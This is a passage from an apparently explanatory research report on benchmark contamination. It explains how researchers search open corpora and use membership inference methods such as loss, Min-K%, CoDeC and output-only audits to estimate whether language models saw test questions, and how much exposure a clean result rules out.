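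They also searched for overlap in the facts. They collected the names of little-known people from the remaining documents and kept only those that appeared fewer than 100 times in the training data. After checking by hand, they had 156 people. Several people can share a name, so if a name appears 90 times, the training data might contain a good deal about the person in question or nothing at all.

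Sui and colleagues also tested commercial models and models with undisclosed training data, but only as unaudited comparisons. They limited the audit to OLMo-2 because they knew of no reliable way to detect pretraining data from a model's behavior. They cite studies in which methods for doing this often did no better than guessing.

### Testing a search on known exposure

Researchers can't easily tell how much a search of a real corpus misses, because nobody has a full list of what it should have found. They can solve this by adding documents themselves. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides suitable material, although its purpose was to study how models memorize. GPT-4o invented events, wrote a fact sheet about each one and turned it into documents in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. It also wrote questions about them, and for the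 multiple-choice tests the researchers used only those it couldn't answer without the document.

The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. Because they had chosen the fictional documents, they knew what each model had seen. The models almost never completed a fictional document word for word before this training, and almost never did so for documents held back from it, which suggests that the texts were new to the models.

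Researchers could use this material to check an overlap measure directly. They could put the news article about an invented event into a corpus, leave out the blog post about the same event, and then search the corpus for the blog post. A word search would probably find little overlap even though the corpus contained most of the facts. Repeating this for many events would measure how often the search misses facts that are in the corpus.

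The training results also give reason not to treat overlap as a measure of what a model has learned. Models memorized the fact sheets almost perfectly, but this helped them least with the questions, and they learned more from the varied documents. In another comparison, the researchers trained a model on two-thirds of the events and tested it on all of them. Its accuracy rose almost as much on questions about the events it had never seen as on questions about the others.

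Kirchenbauer and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from facts and how much from style. They suspect that documents about different events have more in common than intended. The models may have learned what kinds of events GPT-4o tends to invent, much as models in *Shared Imagination* could guess the answers to one another's made-up questions. If so, models can share an advantage on AI-written questions even when a search of the training data correctly finds no trace of the events.

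### What to report as near-zero overlap

A claim of near-zero overlap means little unless researchers say which corpus they searched. Xu and colleagues used the same method to check the same 1,000 MMLU questions against several corpora, and found that 27.7% were contaminated in a large filtered web collection, 13.2% in the Pile and 9.0% in one web crawl from early 2025. Reddy M and Karmakar had no corpus to search, so they used the top five web search results for each question and flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. Such a match shows that a question is public, but not that any particular model trained on it. EsoLang-Bench used counts of public code projects, which are an even rougher substitute for searching the training data.

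A useful report on the Quorvath test might contain the following details, with invented figures.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Corpus | All pretraining and post-training data of one open-corpus model |
| Level | The questions and the rules, but not the general form of tax problems |
| Method | 5-word sequences weighted by rarity, then embeddings and a human check |
| Threshold | Weighted overlap of 20% with any document, or cosine similarity of 0.8 |
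| Result | No matches for any of 500 questions |
| Error rate | In a trial with added copies, the search found 98 of 100 exact copies, 60 of 100 reworded copies and 15 of 100 translated copies |

The search found no matches in this example, but its error rate determines how many copies it could have missed. If the corpus contained reworded copies of four questions, one copy each, the search would miss all four with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, assuming it misses each one independently. Researchers could therefore be fairly confident that there were fewer than four. For translated copies, which the search misses 85% of the time, they could be similarly confident only that there were fewer than 19, because the probability of missing all 19 is 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%.

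Even a few learned mistakes among these 18 questions could noticeably raise two models' error agreement, because the two might both be wrong on only about 45 of the 500 questions, as in the earlier example. Researchers should therefore list every question they find in more than one model's corpus.

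## Checking for overlap when the training data is secret

Most commercial models are closed-corpus models, so outside researchers can't search their training data for a question about Quorvath. They can try membership inference instead, which means guessing from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training corpus. This sometimes gives good evidence that a model has seen a text, but a test on a novel domain needs evidence that it hasn't, and membership inference is much worse at providing that.

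### What each level of access allows

| Access | What researchers can observe | Checks they can run |
|---|---|---|
| Text output (black-box) | The words the model writes | Ask it to complete, recognize or recite a text |
| Token probabilities (gray-box) | How likely each possible next token is, according to the model | Measure how well it predicts a text |
| Full weights (white-box) | All the numbers inside the model | Run the checks above, or train a copy on the text and see how its behavior changes |
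| Developer's own search | The training data | Look for the text directly |

Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate token probabilities themselves, although the weights don't reveal the training data. With commercial models, researchers often have only the text output. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Tells* that companies' APIs provide few token probabilities or none.

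### How well a model predicts a text

Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trains on, so an unusually good prediction may be a sign of exposure. To measure this, researchers run a text through the model, record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculate the loss:

loss = average of −log p

A lower loss means a better prediction. Researchers flag the text as seen if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

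But a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, like a new question made of stock phrases. Several methods try to correct for this. One compares the loss with the text's compressed size, since repetitive text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, on the theory that unseen texts contain more tokens that the model predicts poorly.

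Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, take the model's uncertainty into account:

score = average of (−log p − 0.5 × entropy)

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in two different texts, so −log p is 0.69 in both. In the first text, one other token has the remaining 50%, so the entropy is 0.69 and the score is 0.35. In the second, 100 other tokens share the remaining 50% equally, so the entropy is 3.00 and the score is −0.80. The lower score is stronger evidence of exposure, because the model strongly favored the correct token even though many others were plausible.

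Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of the eight methods Ke and colleagues compared on two public benchmarks, theirs had the best average AUC, but that was only 0.70 on the first benchmark and 0.63 on the second. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts, their method detected 22% of the seen texts on the first and 14% on the second.

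Suppose a model has seen 100 of 1,000 texts. A detector with the better of these two rates will correctly flag 22 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900. Two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms, and it will miss 78 of the texts the model has seen.

### Why the signal is weak

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) suggested two reasons for such poor results. Developers train models on enormous collections and often use each text only once, so a single text may leave little trace. Seen and unseen texts also share many phrases, which makes them harder to tell apart. For example, a new article about an election may repeat much of the content of older ones.

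In output-only tests, a capable model can also often work out the answer without having seen the text. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tests on six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to fill in a missing name, pick an original passage from among paraphrases, continue a passage, or rank an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.42 and 0.57 for every test and model with usable results.

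Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original passage for 92% of the scientific papers it had presumably seen, but also for 82% of papers that came out after its training cutoff. Treating a correct choice as proof of exposure would therefore have been wrong for most of the new papers. Current models are more capable, so they may be even better at guessing the original.

Janicki and colleagues had to assume that the models had trained on the older papers. Their Wikipedia test is also hard to interpret because it compared 2020 and 2025 versions of the same articles. A model could have trained on any passage in the 2025 version that hadn't changed since 2020.

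### Tests that detect the date instead

Some of the better results in this field may have little to do with training data. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its seen texts from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its unseen texts from pages about events after the start of 2023, so a detector can do well by recognizing the period a text describes.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this by classifying texts as seen or unseen in training without using a model's responses. On WikiMIA, they looked for dates and trained a simple program on which words each text contained. On all eight datasets they studied, such methods beat the best published tests that used the model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, also used a word-based classifier and found strong differences between seen and unseen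 texts in six datasets. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), a newer version of WikiMIA probably has the same flaw because its creators changed only the dates.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, checked for the problem in another way, by comparing Wikipedia passages that a developer had held back from training with passages written after 2023. The model had seen neither group, yet membership tests distinguished them, so the tests must have detected a difference between the periods.

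Detectors can confuse a document's age with whether the model trained on it, which is a serious problem for a temporal hold-out. If researchers compare court rulings from 2022 with rulings from last month, a detector may label the old rulings as seen and the new ones as unseen even if the model trained on both or on neither. Uncertain training cutoffs make this error harder to notice.

Researchers can avoid the confusion by randomly choosing which texts a company could see. For example, they could write 600 questions about Quorvath, send a random 300 to the company and keep the rest private. If the company's next model predicts the first 300 much better than the private 300, exposure is the most plausible explanation, since both groups have the same style and date. But the comparison would miss any benefit of exposure that applied equally to both groups, such as learning Quorvath's rules.

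### Whether a model favors the published order

Oren and colleagues proposed a different test in 2024. As Janicki and colleagues describe it, the test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset in its original order than in shuffled orders. Suppose a public file contains 500 questions in random order. Researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to the whole file, then shuffle the questions 99 times and repeat the calculation for each shuffled version. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100 versions. If it does rank first, the model has probably trained on the file.

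The main advantage of this test is that researchers know its false-alarm rate without needing texts the model hasn't seen. That rate holds only if the published order is arbitrary. If the file goes from easy questions to hard ones, a model might assign a higher probability to that order even if it never trained on the file.

However, the test can easily miss exposure if a developer shuffled the questions before training or the model saw reworded copies on separate web pages. The test also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used on many commercial models.

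### Whether another example helps

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). It relies on the fact that a model usually predicts an unfamiliar kind of text better when given an example of it first. If the model was already trained on the dataset, another example helps little and can disrupt what it has memorized.

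To apply CoDeC, researchers measure how well the model predicts an item from a dataset. They then put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again. After doing this for every item, they calculate the score:

CoDeC score = items that the model predicts less well after the example / all items

If the example makes predictions worse for 30 of 300 questions, the score is 10%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. They also recommend comparing several models' scores on the same dataset, because unseen datasets usually score below 20% but can reach 60%, for instance when their items vary widely.

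The researchers tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. Its AUC for telling seen datasets from unseen ones was 0.999, compared with 0.757 for loss and 0.785 for Min-K%. They then applied it to more than 40 recent models, including some with undisclosed training data. Most scored far below the warning level on popular benchmarks, though a few came close to it or scored much higher than other models on particular benchmarks.

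The largest models generally had very low scores. Zawalski and colleagues see this as evidence that larger models rely less on memorization. But the method could also be less sensitive to exposure in large models, and we can't tell from low scores alone which explanation is right. The researchers also trained Qwen3, whose original corpus is undisclosed, on chosen datasets, and its scores rose above 90%. This shows that CoDeC can detect recent, concentrated exposure in that model, but a few copies of a question among trillions of tokens might leave a much weaker trace.

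CoDeC also can't identify which questions a model has seen. When the researchers trained a model on some questions from MMLU, its CoDeC score was high even on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. This could be useful for the Quorvath test, because a high score might be a sign that a model had been trained on other codes from the same program. A few leaked questions would be much harder to notice. Suppose a model has seen 5% of the questions, and the example makes its predictions worse on 95% of those and 10% of the rest. The score would be only 14%, even though the leaked questions could account for many of the mistakes that two models share.

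### An audit that needs only text

CoDeC needs token probabilities, but Lau and colleagues found a way to apply the same idea using only a model's text output. For each document, they find the three most similar documents in the same dataset and use the beginning of each as context. They select up to 16 places in the document where the preceding words also appear in that context. At each place, they ask the model for the next token, once with the context and once without it, and record whether the context changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one:

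score = changes from right to wrong / all changes

The paper illustrates this with two patents and a small model, Pythia-410M. On a patent from the model's training data, the context corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, a score of 85%. On a patent from 2025, the context corrected 10 and spoiled 1, a score of 9%.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on 11 models with known training data. With the threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms, it detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. Six of the nine false alarms were for the same collection of 2025 patents. Under the same conditions, CoDeC detected 110 of the seen datasets, with the same number of false alarms.

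These datasets also differed in date, so the researchers ran a second experiment. For each of 14 models, they randomly chose which of 16 collections of text to train it on, then trained it on each document in those collections once.

| Method | AUC, original training data | AUC, randomly chosen training data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 0.879 |
| Loss corrected for compression | 0.759 | 0.550 |
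| CoDeC | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 0.952 | 0.858 |

The two columns use different models and collections, so small differences between them mean little. The compression method fell almost to chance when exposure was random, which suggests its earlier success came partly from differences between the collections. CoDeC and the new method still worked well. Loss and Min-K% improved, probably because the models had just trained on a small amount of text and fitted it closely.

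Lau and colleagues then tried the method on five commercial models, for at most $133 in total. It didn't give reliable results for any of them. Without context, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied as assistants about 93% of the time instead of continuing the document. Opus got the highest possible score on one mathematics benchmark, but that score came from three changes in a single document.

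Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did continue the documents, but texts they had probably seen scored about the same as texts from 2026. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 42% on Wikipedia and 52% on problems from a mathematics competition held in 2026, after its release. The researchers think that strong models already predict ordinary text so well that the context changes few of their answers. If they are right, the method will become less useful as models improve.

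The audit also requires an interface that lets users write the beginning of the model's reply, and some companies have removed this feature from newer models.

### What later training does to the signal

Developers usually train commercial models further before releasing them, and this post-training can make it harder to detect which texts a model saw earlier. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection*, applied an output-only detector to Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training. On passages from books, the detector's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.888. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 68% of the seen passages before post-training and 54% afterwards.

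A correction raised the second figure to 69%. Yang and colleagues needed texts they knew the model hadn't seen to make this correction, because they had to measure how post-training had changed its responses to unfamiliar material. They acknowledge that such texts are harder to find when the model's cutoff is unknown. Researchers could generate new Quorvath codes instead. The detector's high AUCs may also be partly due to differences in date, since the results were best on WikiMIA.

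Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can also hide exposure to test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined models that had trained on benchmark questions and then went through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. As the reinforcement learning continued, the AUC of every detection method fell on every benchmark. The experiments stopped after 156 steps, far fewer than some developers use, and the paper predicts that much longer training would reduce detection almost to chance. It also argues that the models don't forget the questions during reinforcement learning, so they could still benefit from them when detectors find nothing.

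Post-training affects some methods less than others. Lau and colleagues tested theirs on eight post-trained models, and it detected 81 of 90 training datasets, about the same share as before post-training. But these were small, older models that had mostly learned from example answers or human preferences.

### How much exposure a clean result rules out

A single result can be strong evidence of exposure. Suppose researchers ask a model about Quorvath's tax code without supplying it, and the model correctly states all 20 rules. If each rule was chosen at random from two options, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a million, so the model or its developer almost certainly had access to the code.

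If the model can't state the rules, it may never have seen them, or it may have seen them without memorizing them well enough to recite. To estimate how much exposure is still possible, researchers need the detector's sensitivity, s, the share of seen items it flags.

Suppose they test n randomly drawn questions with a detector that never gives false alarms. If the model has seen a share q of all such questions, each test has probability q × s of producing a flag. The chance of no flags is

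(1 − q × s)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when q × s is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the detector flags nothing, the upper bound on q with 95% confidence is therefore

upper bound = 3 / (n × s)

| Sensitivity | Upper bound when none of 300 questions is flagged |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | No bound |
| Unknown | No bound |

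If the test's sensitivity is 20%, researchers who get a clean result can be fairly confident that the model has seen at most 5% of the questions. If the sensitivity is only 2%, the same result is compatible with the model having seen half of them. If researchers don't know the sensitivity, the result is compatible with any amount of exposure.

Real detectors do give false alarms, which makes the bound weaker. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 15 of 300 unseen questions will be flagged by mistake. If researchers observe exactly 15 flags, the true rate of flags could still be as high as 7.6%, again with 95% confidence. The bound becomes

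upper bound = (7.6% − 5%) / (s − 5%)

Lau and colleagues report that their method detects single documents 17.3% of the time on average at this false-alarm rate, but the detection rate varies widely from model to model.

| Model | Sensitivity | Upper bound after 15 flags among 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 30.2% | 10% |
| Average of 11 models | 17.3% | 21% |
| OLMo 7B | 8.5% | 75% |
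| RWKV-4 14B | 5.1% | No bound |

On RWKV-4 14B, the method flagged seen documents hardly more often than unseen ones. Nobody knows how well it would work on a commercial model whose training data is secret, so researchers can't assume the average in this table applies.

Sensitivity also depends on the kind of exposure. These figures are for documents from the models' training data, and the method might detect reworded questions less often. It also skips the first ten tokens of each text, so a 12-word question leaves little to test. Researchers with a model's weights could train a copy on some of the questions and see how many the detector flags. This would probably overestimate sensitivity, because recent training on a small set leaves a stronger trace than a few copies in a huge corpus.

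### Checking every model in the system

Researchers need to run this check on every model in a multi-model system. Suppose a detector with no false alarms and a sensitivity of 20% flags none of 300 test questions for each of three models. To have 95% confidence in all three bounds at once, researchers should allow each bound a third of the 5% risk of error. The 3 in the formula then becomes 4.1, and the bound for each model rises from 5% to 6.8%.

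Together, the bounds allow up to about 20% of the questions to be in at least one model's training data. Up to about 10% could be in the data of two or more models, because each shared question counts towards at least two of the bounds. Companies often collect text from the same sources, so researchers shouldn't assume that the models' exposures are independent. Under that assumption, only about 1.3% of the questions would be shared, even at the upper bounds.

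In a test of 500 questions, 10% is 50 questions, which is more than the about 45 that two models might both get wrong in the earlier example. So even after three clean results, shared exposure could still explain most of the matching mistakes.

If we don't know the detector's sensitivity for one of the three models, we can't bound how many questions at least one model has seen. If we don't know it for two, we also can't bound how many questions those two have both seen. Passing results for the other models don't provide the missing bounds.

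### Marker strings, statements and outside searches

Test creators can make exposure easier to detect by adding a marker string, a long random code, to every copy of a test. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove the files that contain it. Researchers can give a model the first half of the marker and ask for the rest. If the second half is 16 random characters, each with 16 possible values, the chance of guessing it is about one in 18 quintillion, so a correct answer is excellent evidence of exposure.

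But a model that can't complete the marker could still have seen the test, because people may copy a question to a forum without the marker, and a model that trained on one marked file may not remember it. A model could also learn the marker from a page that only discusses it, so completing the marker doesn't prove that the model saw the questions.

Developers could instead search their own training data and publish what they find. They have the best access, since they can check post-training data and stored customer conversations as well as web text. But outsiders would find it hard to verify these reports, and developers have an interest in reporting no overlap. Even an honest search can miss a lot, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that standard methods for removing test material miss most reworded questions.

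A developer's statement about overlap is more useful if it gives the details researchers would report for an open corpus, especially the search's error rate. Without those details, a statement that a company "found no contamination" is hard to interpret.

A trusted third party could run the search inside the company and publish only the results. This would keep the training data confidential while reducing the conflict of interest. The third party would need access to all the relevant data, including material the company bought or generated with other models. It would also have to add its own test copies to measure the search's error rate. If it used the same method at every company, researchers could also learn which questions appeared in more than one corpus.

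In the earlier example of an open corpus, a search that found no matches put the upper limit on exposure at about three reworded questions out of 500. None of the behavioral tests described above can set such a tight limit for a commercial model.

Both kinds of search require researchers to share their questions. They should first fix the model versions and record all the answers, so that sharing the questions can't affect the results.

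### Adding models with open training data

If a company won't allow a search of its training data, researchers can add an open-corpus model to the test. If a search shows that the open-corpus model has seen at most three of 500 questions, its overlap with any other model is at most three questions, even if the other model's training data is completely secret.

If the open-corpus model and a commercial model still choose the same wrong answers on Quorvath questions more often than chance predicts, shared exposure to the questions can't explain much of the agreement. If the search also covered Quorvath's rules and found nothing, shared exposure to the rules is also unlikely. The models may instead have learned the same habits from real tax law, or they may misread the supplied code in the same way.

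Researchers can also compare how often pairs of models make the same mistakes. If two commercial models share mistakes with each other more often than either does with the open-corpus model, they may have seen some of the questions. They may also just be closer in ability, since more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Including several open-corpus models would help, ideally some about as accurate on the test as the commercial ones.

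Researchers can also use open-corpus models to measure a detector's sensitivity. They can search the corpus to find out which texts a model has seen, then count how many of those the detector flags. But the result applies only to that model, and sensitivity in Lau and colleagues' study ranged from about 5% to 30% even among models whose training data was known.
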